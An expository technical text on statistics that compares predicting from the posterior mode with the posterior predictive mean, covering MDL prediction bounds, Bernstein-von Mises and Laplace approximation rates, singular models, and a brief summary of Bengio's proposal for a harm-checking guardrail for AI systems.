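Sometimes the mean is a value that cannot occur or that nobody should act on. For example, a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes goes through the obstacle. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Settling*, calls this "conditional mean collapse" and proves that it happens whenever a mixture of two valid outputs is invalid and those outputs occur in the data with the same weights as in the mixture. In 100 simulated layouts with two clear routes each, the averaged route always hit an obstacle, while a procedure that started at the average and moved step by step to a nearby clear route succeeded in 99. Saad Saoud notes that a larger model wouldn't help, because even a perfect model would predict the mean under this loss.

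In such cases the algebra is still correct, but squared loss is the wrong penalty, because squared distance from the route somebody eventually takes is a poor measure of the damage from hitting a wall.

Image reconstruction has a milder version of the problem. Bendel and colleagues write that the posterior mean of an image has the lowest squared error but often looks unrealistically smooth, because it blends many sharp possibilities. When used to fill in a missing part of a face, the mean is also biased towards the most common race in the prior. Individual posterior draws look sharp and vary as real faces do, but on average they have twice the squared error of the mean. Averaging a few draws gives a result between the mean and a single draw.

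## Predicting from the posterior mode instead

Most people who fit a model to data don't average over hypotheses. They search for the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability or density, which statisticians call the **posterior mode** or the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, and then predict with that hypothesis alone. Its mean prediction is the **mode prediction**:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta), \qquad \hat y = f_{\theta^*}(x).$$

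The search minimises the negative log posterior, as in the earlier gradient-descent example. Up to a constant, this is $-\ln p(D\mid\theta) - \ln p(\theta)$, where the first term measures misfit to the data and the second is a penalty from the prior. A Gaussian prior centred on zero gives a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, known in machine learning as weight decay. Poland and Hutter point out in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that training one neural network with a penalty against overfitting, then predicting with that network alone, approximates this procedure.

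### What the mode is good for

The mode takes little computation to find and use. Comparing two hypotheses requires only the ratio of their posterior probabilities, so the integral $p(D)$ cancels. Prediction then requires storing and running only one model. A single model can also be inspected. For example, a doctor can read the coefficients of one risk formula, but an average of a thousand nonlinear formulas has no single set of coefficients to read.

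For a finite set of hypotheses, the mode is also the best choice when the task is to name the true hypothesis under **zero-one loss**, which is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for the right one. The expected loss of naming $\theta$ is $1 - p(\theta\mid D)$, so the most probable hypothesis minimizes it.

Naming a hypothesis is a different task from predicting an outcome, though. In the earlier example with posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the most probable hypothesis was the best one to name but gave the worst prediction of the three.

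The mode's prediction also depends on how the model lists its hypotheses. If two parameter settings make exactly the same predictions and share that 0.4 equally, each has 0.2, and the mode moves to one of the other hypotheses. The average prediction does not change. Neural networks have many such duplicates. Poland and Hutter (2005) note in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* that swapping two hidden units in the same layer leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. Duplicates do no harm if every function has the same number of copies, but otherwise the mode favours functions with fewer copies.

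### Zero-one loss with continuous parameters

When a parameter varies continuously, every value has probability zero, so every guess has an expected zero-one loss of 1. The usual fix is to count a guess as correct if it lies within a small distance $r$ of the truth. The best guess is then the centre of the window of width $2r$ that contains the most posterior probability. As $r$ shrinks, the probability in a window divided by its width tends to the density at its centre. Many textbooks conclude that the best guess tends to the peak of the density, which would make the mode a limit of Bayes estimators (estimates that minimise an expected loss).

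This works for the part that passed three tests. The density falls steadily from $\theta=0$, so the best window starts at 0 and the best guess is $r$, which tends to the mode, 0, as the window narrows.

It can fail, however, because functions can converge at every point without their highest points converging to the highest point of the limit. Bassett and Deride (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, built a continuous density with a single mode, at 0, for which the claim is false. Near 0 the density is $1-\sqrt{2|\theta|}$, a sharp spike of height 1 that contains a third of the probability. The rest lies in an infinite row of flat-topped bumps starting near 1, 2, 3 and so on, where bump $n$ has height $1-2^{-n}$ and is about $2^{-n}$ wide. A window 1/64 wide centred on 0 contains a probability of 0.0143, because the spike falls away so quickly. The same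 window on the sixth bump contains 0.0154. Each time the window shrinks to a quarter of its width, the best guess moves two bumps to the right, so it never approaches 0.

Bassett and Deride also found a condition under which the claim holds. For some level, the region where the density exceeds that level must be bounded and contain an interval (or a ball, with several parameters). Their counterexample violates this because infinitely many bumps rise above any level below 1. Every single-peaked density, meaning one where the region above each level is convex, meets the condition, so the usual claim is right for many textbook posteriors.

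Even where the claim holds, it gives little support for using the mode to predict, because once the window is narrow enough, an estimate of the failure rate that is 0.01 too high gets the same penalty as one that is 0.9 too high.

Other losses also have the mode as their best estimate. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, mentions work by Burger and Lucka on Bregman losses of this kind. A version with one parameter is short. Write the posterior density as $e^{-g(\theta)}$, where $g$ is convex and the density falls to zero at both ends, and let the loss of reporting $a$ be

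$$L(a,\theta) = g(a) - g(\theta) - g'(\theta)(a-\theta).$$

The expected loss depends on $a$ only through $g(a) - a\,\mathbb{E}[g'(\theta)]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[g'(\theta)] = \int g'(\theta)e^{-g(\theta)}\,d\theta = 0$, the best report minimizes $g$, so it is the posterior mode. This loss takes the tangent at the truth, whereas the Bregman losses that lead to the mean take it at the report. If the posterior is Gaussian, $g$ is quadratic, both kinds of loss reduce to squared loss, and the mean and mode coincide. Otherwise, this argument supports reporting the mode only if the forecaster is scored by a loss built from the posterior itself, which seems unlikely.

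### The mode depends on the coordinates

After three passes, the posterior density $4(1-\theta)^3$ is highest at $\theta = 0$, so predicting from the mode means predicting that the part will never fail. The expected squared error is 0.20, as before, against 0.16 for the mean. The excess error is 0.067 for the mode, 2.5 times the 0.027 for the mean.

Now let the engineer describe the same part by its log-odds of failure, $\lambda = \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. Statisticians often prefer this scale because it runs over all real numbers. The beliefs are unchanged, but the new scale stretches some ranges of $\theta$ more than others, which changes the density. To convert the density, multiply it by $d\theta/d\lambda = \theta(1-\theta)$:

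$$p(\lambda\mid D) = 4(1-\theta)^3\cdot\theta(1-\theta) = 4\,\theta(1-\theta)^4.$$

This is highest where $1/\theta = 4/(1-\theta)$, at $\theta = 0.2$. The mode has moved from a part that never fails to one that fails 20% of the time, and other scales give different modes.

| Scale | Posterior density on that scale | Failure rate at the mode |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | $4(1-\theta)^3$ | 0 |
| $\sqrt\theta$ | $8\sqrt\theta\,(1-\theta)^3$ | 0.143 |
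| log-odds | $4\,\theta(1-\theta)^4$ | 0.2 |
| $\ln\theta$ | $4\,\theta(1-\theta)^3$ | 0.25 |

There is even a scale, $1-(1-\theta)^4$, on which the density is flat and every failure rate is a mode.

The predictive mean is 0.2 on all of these scales. It is an integral, and a change of scale multiplies the density by the same factor that it divides the width of each small slice by, so the two changes cancel. The mode on the log-odds scale gives the right answer here because, for any Beta$(a,b)$ posterior, it converts back to the probability $a/(a+b)$, which is the posterior mean. There is no general rule for finding a scale on which the mode gives the mean.

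Changing units, say from metres to feet, leaves the mode in place because it stretches every range equally. The likelihood alone also peaks at the same hypothesis on every scale, since it isn't a density over $\theta$. The posterior mode can move under other changes of scale because the prior is a density over $\theta$. A penalty on the squared size of a network's weights therefore favours different functions from the same penalty applied to, say, the logarithms of those weights.

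### A penalised fit can be a posterior mean

Minimising a misfit plus a penalty can give the posterior mean rather than the mode. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, proved this for denoising, where someone observes a signal plus Gaussian noise and wants the signal back. For any prior on the signal, the posterior mean is the solution of a penalised least-squares problem. The penalty in that problem is generally different from the negative logarithm of the prior, which is the penalty that gives the mode.

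A small example makes the difference visible. Suppose the signal $z$ is either $-1$ or $1$, with equal probability, and the noise has variance 1. After an observation of $y = 0.5$, the signal is 1 with probability 0.73. The mode is 1, and the posterior mean is $\tanh(0.5) = 0.46$. Their expected squared errors are 1.08 and 0.79. Liu gives the penalty that reproduces the mean. For noise variance $t$ it is

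$$R_t(z) = \tfrac12\big[(1+z)\ln(1+z) + (1-z)\ln(1-z)\big] - \frac{z^2}{2t}$$

for $z$ between $-1$ and 1, and infinite elsewhere. Adding the misfit $(z-y)^2/(2t)$ cancels the $z^2$ terms, and setting the derivative to zero gives $z = \tanh(y/t)$, the posterior mean.

Someone who saw only this penalty and treated it as the negative logarithm of a prior would infer a distribution that is nearly flat between $-1$ and 1 and highest at 0, but under the real prior the signal is never 0. The same answer can be the mode under one prior and the mean under another, so the fitting procedure alone doesn't determine whether it is a mode or a mean.

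Gribonval and Machart, in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*, studied the same question for linear inverse problems, such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one. Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators*, proved a similar result for a variant of the Poisson noise that arises when a detector counts photons.

None of this offers an easy way to get the mean from an ordinary fit. The right penalty is derived from the posterior mean, so finding it is generally as hard as computing the mean. It also changes with the noise, whereas under a fixed prior the penalty that gives the mode stays the same at every noise level and only the weight on the misfit changes. Liu proved that if a prior is confined to a bounded region and doesn't put all its probability on one point, no single penalty reproduces the posterior mean at two noise levels.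 Gaussian priors aren't bounded, so this result doesn't apply to them, and a quadratic penalty gives their posterior mean at every noise level.

Reusing a penalty at a different variance can add little error. In the example with signals of $\pm1$, Liu applied the penalty for variance 2 to data with variance 3 and found an excess error of 0.0026, which is small compared with the signal's variance of 1. A compromise penalty had an excess error of about 0.0006 at both variances.

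### Density and mass

With many parameters, the region around the posterior mode can contain almost no probability. For example, if the posterior over 100 parameters makes them independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, its density is highest where all of them are 0. Each squared parameter averages 1, so the squared length of a posterior draw averages 100, and about 95% of draws lie at a distance between 8.6 and 11.4 from the origin. The probability that a draw lies within distance 1 of the mode is about $2\times10^{-80}$.

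The density at distance 10 is lower than at the peak by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. But the volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ grows as $r^{99}$, so the probability of lying near distance $r$ is proportional to $r^{99}e^{-r^2/2}$, which is largest at $r = \sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95.

The same thing happens without densities or coordinates. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with probability $6.5\times10^{-23}$. A forecaster who used that sequence to predict the number of heads would say 100, when the average is 60.

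How much this matters depends on the prediction. If the model predicts the sum of the 100 Gaussian parameters, the mode prediction and the posterior predictive mean are both 0, so the mode gives the best prediction even though posterior draws almost never land near it. If the model predicts the squared length, the posterior predictive mean is 100 but the mode prediction is 0. The posterior variance of the squared length is 200, so the excess error is 200 for the mean and $200 + 100^2 = 10{,}200$ for the mode. A neural network is nonlinear in its weights, so there is no general reason to expect the two predictions to agree, although they are often close when the sample is large.

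### The cost over a long sequence

The examples so far each involve a single prediction. Mathematicians have also proved how much total error the two methods can make over a long run of predictions, when each outcome is revealed before the next prediction.

A forecaster predicts a sequence of symbols, such as heads and tails, one symbol at a time. The forecaster has a finite or countably infinite list of candidate processes, each with a prior weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. One candidate, $\mu$, generates the sequence, and its weight is $w$. Before each symbol, the forecaster gives a probability for every possible next symbol $a$. The forecaster's deviation at that step is the sum, over all symbols, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the true one.

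A Bayesian forecaster uses the posterior predictive distribution, called the **Bayes mixture** in this field and written $\xi$. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that its total expected deviation, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most the logarithm of $1/w$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\sum_a\big(\mu(a\mid x_{<t}) - \xi(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \le \ln\frac1w,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the symbols before step $t$. The proof is short. The deviation at each step is at most the expected value of $\ln(\mu/\xi)$ for the next symbol. Adding these up over $n$ steps gives the expected value of $\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}$, the log ratio of the probabilities that $\mu$ and $\xi$ assign to the whole string. The mixture contains $\mu$ with weight $w$, so $\xi(x_{1:n})$ is never smaller than $w\,\mu(x_{1:n})$, and the log ratio is never larger than $\ln(1/w)$.

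For $w = 2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the bound is 13.9. With two symbols, the deviation includes the same error twice, so the total excess squared error in predicting a yes/no outcome coded as 1 or 0 is at most 6.9 for a sequence of any length.

*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proved the corresponding bounds for the mode. Under minimum description length (MDL), specifying a process with weight $w_\nu$ takes $-\log_2 w_\nu$ bits, and encoding the data with that process takes $-\log_2\nu(x)$ more, so the process with the shortest total description is the posterior mode. The paper analysed two ways of predicting with the mode. The static method picks the mode given the symbols so far and uses that process's forecast, which is the mode prediction in the sense used here. The dynamic method finds a new mode for each possible next symbol and compares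 their scores, which takes more computation.

| Forecast | Bound on the total expected deviation | Value for $w=2^{-20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | $\ln(1/w)$ | 13.9 |
| Static mode | $21/w$ | 22,020,096 |
| Static mode, rescaled | $32/w$ | 33,554,432 |
| Dynamic mode, rescaled | $1/w+\ln(1/w)$ | about 1,048,590 |
| Dynamic mode | $8/w$ | 8,388,608 |

Rescaling means dividing the forecast probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. The static forecast already adds up to 1 when the candidates are ordinary probability distributions, so the relevant bound is normally $21/w$. (The exceptions are candidates such as computer programs that may never produce another symbol.)

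The factor $1/w$ comes from taking a maximum over processes. Let $\varrho(x)$ be the largest value, over all processes, of the process's weight times the probability it gives to the string $x$. A different process can attain the maximum for each possible next symbol, so the values for the continuations can add up to more than $\varrho(x)$, and rescaling them takes probability away from the true symbol. Poland and Hutter showed that these losses add up to at most $1/w$ over the whole sequence. The 21 is an artefact of the proof. The distance between the truth and the dynamic forecast contributes $\sqrt8$, the distance between the dynamic and static forecasts contributes $\sqrt3$, and $(\sqrt8+\sqrt3)^2$ is just under 21.

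#### A machine that never breaks

The $1/w$ dependence can actually occur. Poland and Hutter give an example that can be pictured as a machine that works every day but may eventually break for good. Under candidate $i$, for $i$ from 1 to $N-1$, the machine breaks on day $i$. Under the last candidate, which is the true one, it never breaks. All $N$ candidates have weight $1/N$.

On each of the first $N-1$ days, one surviving candidate predicts a breakdown that day and all the others predict another working day. The best score for each prediction is $1/N$, because taking the maximum ignores how many candidates make that prediction. The dynamic forecast is therefore a 50% chance of a breakdown on each of these days, and the total deviation is $(N-1)/2$, or about 524,000 when $N = 2^{20}$.

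When $k$ candidates survive, the mixture gives a breakdown probability $1/k$, which is about one in a million on day 1. Its total deviation is $2\left(\frac1{2^2}+\frac1{3^2}+\dots+\frac1{N^2}\right)$, which is below 1.3 for every $N$.

The static forecast can do even worse than the dynamic one here. If the prior weights fall very slightly from each candidate to the next, with the true one last, the most probable surviving candidate is always the one that predicts a breakdown today. The static forecast then gives a breakdown probability 1 on each of the first 1,048,575 days and is wrong every time.

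#### Coins, and where the gap closes

The gap also appears with ordinary coins. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the true coin is fair and the other candidates land heads with probability $\frac12+\frac14$, $\frac12+\frac18$, $\frac12+\frac1{16}$ and so on. With $2^{20}$ equally weighted candidates, the posterior mode's total expected squared error in the probability of heads is at least $(2^{20}-5)/84$, or about 12,500, while the mixture's is at most 6.9.

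These losses are much less worrying than the machine's, because nearly all of them come extremely late. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability $\frac12+2^{-k-1}$ takes on the order of $4^k$ flips, so after a billion flips only the first fifteen or so candidates have added their losses. The error is also small at every step. Poland and Hutter state that its expected square after $n$ flips is at most $\log_2(1/w)/n$, which is 0.002 after 10,000 flips when $w = 2^{-20}$.

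For many sets of coins, the mode's total squared error is of order $\log_2(1/w)$, like the mixture's bound. This is true if the false candidates near the true one have small weights, so that a false candidate of weight $2^{-j}$ is never closer to the truth than about $2^{-aj}$ for some constant $a$. The condition holds, for example, when the candidates are all fractions with a finite binary expansion and longer expansions get smaller weights. It also holds for sets made by applying a polynomial to those fractions, provided that no two fractions give the same value.

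The mode also predicts well when there are few coins. With $N$ candidates the total is of order $N+\log_2(1/w)$, whatever their positions, so the loss from using the mode is small with ten coins but can be large with a million.

Poland and Hutter leave open when the mode does well on data that are not independent and identically distributed. The example of the machine that never breaks shows that some extra assumption is necessary. Poland and Hutter also extended the comparison of mixture and mode to regression, where the outcome is a real number, using a different measure of distance between distributions. The bounds are again $\ln(1/w)$ for the mixture and $21/w$ for the mode. All these results assume that the true process is on the list.

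### Confident predictions about harm

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio argues that current training methods tend to settle on one explanation of the data when many others fit about as well. An advanced AI trained this way can be confidently wrong, possibly about whether an action would kill people.

Suppose a system's data are consistent with only two theories. One has a posterior probability of 0.98 and predicts that a proposed action is harmless. The other has a probability of 0.02 and predicts a disaster. Predicting from the posterior mode gives a zero chance of disaster, while the posterior predictive mean is 2%. As with the rare disaster earlier, using the mode raises the expected squared loss by only $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. But someone who approved a thousand such actions, each depending on a separate question of this kind, should expect about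 twenty disasters.

More data does not always remove the problem. Bengio points out that different causal theories can fit even an infinite amount of passively observed data. For example, if two quantities always rise and fall together, the first may cause the second or the second may cause the first. The two theories differ only in their predictions about what happens when somebody intervenes.

He proposes training a neural network to approximate the posterior over theories and then searching for a plausible theory that predicts harm. The system would reject an action if, for any theory $H$, the probability that $H$ is true and the action causes harm exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the disaster theory above would block the action.

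This rule is stricter than the mode but isn't the same as averaging. If a hundred theories each have a probability of 0.1% and all predict a disaster, none reaches the 1% threshold, yet together they contribute 10% to the probability of disaster. A rule that looks at theories one at a time therefore needs a threshold much lower than the total acceptable risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that would compute the probability of harm from a candidate action and compare it with a chosen risk tolerance. If that probability were computed as an average over theories, it would include the contributions of all hundred.

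Either version depends on how good the approximate posterior is. Bengio worries least about false theories that the network wrongly treats as plausible, because they only make the system too cautious. He sees a serious danger in plausible theories that the network has missed. The network almost never produces them, so sampling from it won't reveal them, and they add nothing to the average. He suggests searching more widely than the network's own samples and including theories that people have already published, so that the system would at least account for any harm that a human scientist could have predicted.

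## Checking whether one fitted model is close enough

In some common models, the mode prediction equals the posterior predictive mean. In many others, the two are so close with enough data that averaging isn't worth the trouble. Someone with a single fitted model needs to know whether either case applies.

### Models in which the two predictions agree

Suppose an outcome equals an unknown multiple of an input plus noise, $y = \theta x + \text{noise}$. The noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior on $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

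$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - \theta x_i)^2 + \frac{\theta^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

This is a quadratic function of $\theta$, so the posterior is Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian is also its mode:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

The prediction at a new input, $\theta x$, is linear in $\theta$, so its posterior average is $\hat\theta x$, the same prediction the posterior mode gives. With $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$ and two observations, $y=2$ at $x=1$ and $y=3$ at $x=2$, the estimate is $\hat\theta = 8/6$, and both the posterior average and the mode give a prediction of 4 at $x=3$.

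Ridge regression handles many inputs by fitting a linear model by least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. The posterior is still Gaussian and the predictions are still linear. If the penalty matches the noise and the prior, a single ridge fit gives the best prediction under squared loss.

The predictive variances still differ. In the example, the posterior variance of $\theta$ is 1/6, so the posterior predictive distribution at $x=3$ has variance $1 + 9/6 = 2.5$. The fitted model gives a variance of 1. Its 95% range would contain the outcome only about 78% of the time, and its expected log loss would be 0.29 higher than that of the posterior predictive distribution.

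Gaussian-process regression puts a Gaussian distribution over functions, so the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Lemm (2001), in *Exact predictive density*, shows that here too the exact predictive distribution has the same mean as the one from the posterior mode. Their variances differ by the posterior variance of the function at the test input.

The agreement depends on the prior as well as on the linear model. The lasso, another penalised fit, corresponds to a prior density proportional to $e^{-c|\theta|}$ for some $c > 0$. With $c = 1$ and one observation of 1 with noise variance 1, the posterior mode is exactly 0 and the posterior mean is 0.50.

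### Large samples

With enough data, many other posteriors become nearly Gaussian. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions for this:

- The data are independent draws from one of the hypotheses, and the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow.
- The true parameter value lies inside the allowed range rather than on its edge, and the prior density there is positive and continuous.
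- The likelihood is smooth, and its logarithm curves downwards in every direction at the truth, on average over the data.
- Enough data can distinguish the true value from every other value.

Under these conditions the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with a variance that shrinks like $1/n$ for $n$ examples. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, measures how close the two are by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Two distributions can be close in total variation and still have very different means, because a small probability far away can move a mean a long way. *A Bernstein-von Mises Theorem for Generalized Fiducial Distributions* (2024) attributes a separate limit theorem for posterior means to Bickel and Yahav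 (1969).

Suppose a part passes all $n$ tests. With a uniform prior, the posterior density of its failure probability $\theta$ is proportional to $(1-\theta)^n$. This density never looks Gaussian, however large $n$ is, because its mode is at 0, the edge of the range, and it falls on only one side. The posterior mean, $1/(n+2)$, is about as large as the posterior standard deviation. After 1,000 passes, the mode's excess error is still about twice the minimum, although both are tiny.

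### How fast the gap shrinks

In the ordinary case, a short expansion gives the size of the gap. Let $f(\theta)$ be the mean prediction of hypothesis $\theta$ at some input, and let $\hat\theta$ be the posterior mode. Near the mode,

$$f(\theta) \approx f(\hat\theta) + f'(\hat\theta)\,(\theta-\hat\theta) + \tfrac12 f''(\hat\theta)\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^2.$$

Averaging over the posterior turns $\theta-\hat\theta$ into the difference between the posterior mean and the mode. It turns $(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$ into the posterior variance plus the square of that difference, which is small enough to drop. So

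$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[f(\theta)\mid D]}_{\text{average prediction}} \approx \underbrace{f(\hat\theta)}_{\text{mode prediction}} + \underbrace{f'(\hat\theta)}_{\text{slope}}\,(\text{mean}-\text{mode}) + \tfrac12 \underbrace{f''(\hat\theta)}_{\text{curvature}}\times \text{posterior variance}.$$

Watanabe (2018), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, proves that in well-behaved models the posterior variance and the difference between the posterior mean and mode are both of order $1/n$. The mode's prediction therefore differs from the posterior predictive mean by order $1/n$, which adds squared error of order $1/n^2$. The minimum excess error is of order $1/n$, so the relative increase from using the mode shrinks like $1/n$.

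Parts that fail one test in ten, under a uniform prior, show the rate:

| Tests | Mode | Mean | Squared gap | Posterior variance | Extra excess error from using the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.0044 | 0.0107 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.000062 | 0.00093 | 6.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1008 | 0.00000064 | 0.000090 | 0.7% |

Most of the error in predicting a single test is noise, so even the 42% is a small part of the total. After ten tests, the expected squared error on the next is 0.139 with the mean and 0.143 with the mode.

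The curvature term matters when the prediction isn't linear in the parameter. The chance that the next two tests both fail, for example, is $f(\theta) = \theta^2$. After 10 failures in 100 tests, predicting with the mode gives 0.0100, which is 20% below the exact posterior average of 0.01256. The slope term adds $0.2 \times 0.00784 = 0.0016$ and the curvature term adds 0.0009, which brings the prediction to 0.0125 and removes nearly all of the error.

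The mean and mode differ because the posterior is lopsided. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) gives the leading term of the difference, which for one parameter is $-g'''(\hat\theta)/\big(2g''(\hat\theta)^2\big)$, where $g$ is the negative log posterior. For the parts this is $0.8/n$, and the exact difference is $0.8/(n+2)$. With five failures in ten tests the posterior is symmetric, so the third derivative is zero and the mean equals the mode.

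Katsevich also simulated logistic regression with two coefficients. With 20 to 40 examples, the posterior was visibly skewed and its mean was some way from its mode. As the data grew, the gap between mean and mode shrank like $1/\sqrt n$ in posterior standard deviations, or $1/n$ in ordinary units. Adding the leading term to the mode left an error that fell faster, like $n^{-3/2}$.

### Parameters that grow in number with the data

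The $1/n$ rate is for a fixed number of parameters, $d$. Suppose 500 of 1,000 observations fall into one category. With two categories and a uniform prior over their probabilities, the mode and mean for that category are both 0.5. With 1,000 categories the mode is still 0.5, but the mean is $501/2{,}000$, or about 0.25, because a uniform prior over 1,000 probabilities has as much influence as 1,000 extra observations, one in each category. The mean is the best prediction for someone who holds that prior, but few people would.

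For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, Katsevich proved that the posterior becomes Gaussian if $n$ is much larger than $d^2$, up to a factor that depends on the model. This factor is a constant for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. Earlier proofs had required $d^3$. In a paper on the Laplace approximation (the Gaussian that matches the posterior's peak and curvature), Katsevich proved that $d^2 \ll n$ is also necessary in general. A model with 1,000 parameters would need well over a million examples, and one with a million parameters would need well over a trillion.

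Linear regression with Gaussian noise needs only $d \ll n$, because its log likelihood is already quadratic. For other models, the case where $n$ is between $d$ and $d^2$ was largely unexplored until recently. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) shows that as long as $d \ll n$, the posterior average of a smooth function can be computed from derivatives at the mode, with an error of order $d^{L+1}/n^L$ for an expansion to order $L$. With 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, $d^2/n$ is 10, so the Gaussian approximation fails, but a longer expansion works because $d^3/n^2$ is 0.1 and $d^4/n^3$ is 0.001. Once $d$ is a fixed fraction of $n$, the posterior no longer concentrates around its mode and these methods stop working.

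For squared loss, the requirement is milder than $d^2 \ll n$. In Katsevich's logistic simulations, with 5 to 80 coefficients, the distance from mode to mean over all coefficients together was of order $d/\sqrt n$ posterior standard deviations. For a typical input, the squared gap in the input's score is therefore of order $d^2/n^2$. The posterior variance of the score is of order $d/n$, so the mode's excess error is above the minimum by a fraction of order $d/n$. With 100 coefficients and 100,000 examples, that is about 0.1%, up to a constant factor. For an input that points in the same direction as the shift from mode to mean, the fraction can be of order $d^2/n$, or 10%.

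The number of parameters can also overstate the difficulty, because a strong prior constrains many directions before any data arrive and leaves a smaller effective dimension. *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) gives error bounds for one Bayesian inverse problem (recovering an unknown from indirect measurements) that don't depend on the dimension. A prior that favors models with few inputs can also help when only a few inputs matter. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) proves that, if the relevant effects are strong enough, the posterior concentrates on the relevant inputs and behaves as if they had been known in advance.

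### Several separate peaks

The expansion around the mode describes only the peak that contains it. Suppose the posterior has two narrow peaks whose hypotheses make different predictions, and the peak with the mode holds probability $w$. The mode's excess error is then $V/w$, where $V$ is the posterior variance of the predictions and the minimum excess error, which the posterior mean achieves. The mode's excess error is 11% higher than the mean's for $w = 0.9$, twice as high for $w = 0.5$, and ten times as high for $w = 0.1$. Such a small $w$ is possible because a tall, thin peak can contain very little probability.

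Multiple peaks in the posterior are not a problem here if they represent the same function, as when two hidden units are swapped. If the peaks make different predictions for inputs like those in the data, more data will soon make one of them more probable than the others. More data of the same kind won't do this when their predictions differ only for other kinds of input.

Separate peaks with different predictions occur in small neural networks. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied networks with two layers of weights and restricted the first layer to 200,000 randomly drawn settings. For each setting, fitting the last layer is a Gaussian linear regression, so the posterior predictive distribution is exactly a weighted mixture of 200,000 Gaussians. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings had a weight above one in a million. With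 100 or 1,000 inputs and about as many examples as hidden units, often only one setting did.

Despite that last result, one setting may not be enough. Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 settings that fitted the training data equally well, and found that the settings' predictions fell into separate groups even when there were as many examples as hidden units. The spread of predictions did not shrink when they enlarged the network and the data in proportion. A finite list of settings only roughly approximates a continuous prior, which might fill the gaps between the groups. They point out that even then a single setting would understate the uncertainty.

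### Singular models

Watanabe calls a model **regular** for a given truth if exactly one parameter setting fits best and the expected log loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and **singular** otherwise. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that neural networks are singular, so the Laplace approximation is inappropriate for them. Curves and surfaces of weights compute the same function, so the posterior doesn't approach a Gaussian around one point.

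A small example is the model $y = abx + \text{noise}$ when the true slope is zero. Every setting with $a=0$ or $b=0$ is exactly right, and the expected excess log loss of any other setting is proportional to $a^2b^2$. In the square where $a$ and $b$ lie between −1 and 1, the settings with $a^2b^2 \le 0.0001$ cover 5.6% of the area. For a regular model with loss $a^2+b^2$, the settings with $a^2+b^2 \le 0.0001$ cover 0.008%.

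The **learning coefficient** $\lambda$ measures how quickly this share shrinks. If $K$ is a setting's expected excess log loss over the truth, the prior probability of the settings with $K \le \varepsilon$ behaves like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ for small $\varepsilon$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$. In the example, $d/2$ is 1 but $\lambda$ is 1/2. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that a singular model's $\lambda$ is never above $d/2$ and often well below it.

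Watanabe proved that if the truth is one of the model's hypotheses, then under some technical conditions the posterior predictive distribution has an expected excess log loss of $\lambda/n$, plus terms that vanish faster. Here is a rough argument for why. After $n$ examples, the hypotheses that remain plausible are those with $K$ below about $1/n$, and their total prior probability is about $n^{-\lambda}$. As with Solomonoff's bound, predicting every example from the posterior gives a total excess log loss of about minus the logarithm of that probability, which is $\lambda\ln n$. The excess log loss on the next example is the increase in this total, $\lambda\ln(n+1)-\lambda\ln n$, which is about $\lambda/n$.

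The coefficient is different for the mode. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) reports Watanabe's result that maximum likelihood, and similarly the mode, has an expected excess log loss of $S/n$. Here $S$ comes from the maximum of a random process over the best-fitting settings, and it can be much larger than $\lambda$.

| Prediction from | Expected excess log loss, regular model | Singular model |
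|---|---|---|
| The posterior average | $d/(2n)$ | $\lambda/n$ |
| One posterior draw | $d/n$ | $(\lambda+\nu)/n$ |
| Maximum likelihood or the mode | $d/(2n)$ | $S/n$ |

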